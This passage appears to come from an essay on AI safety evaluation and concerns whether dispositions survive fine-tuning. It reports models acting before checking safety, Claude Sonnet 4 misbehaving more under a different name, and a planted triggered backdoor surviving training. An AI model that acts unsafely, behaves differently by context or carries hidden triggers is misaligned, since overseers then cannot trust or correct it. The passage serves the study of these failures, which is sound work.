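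Testing whether a disposition reappears in unusual contexts is the most relevant test for safety and the hardest to interpret. All 19 openly available models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking whether an action was safe, although his four main models had already had safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a different name. In both cases, fine-tuning may never have affected behaviour in those contexts, in which case it hadn't covered anything there. Hubinger and colleagues could be sure that the behaviour they planted had survived because they knew what triggered it. Finding a trait from pretraining also shows that it survived, but nobody knows which contexts to try, so failing to find it doesn't show that it has gone.
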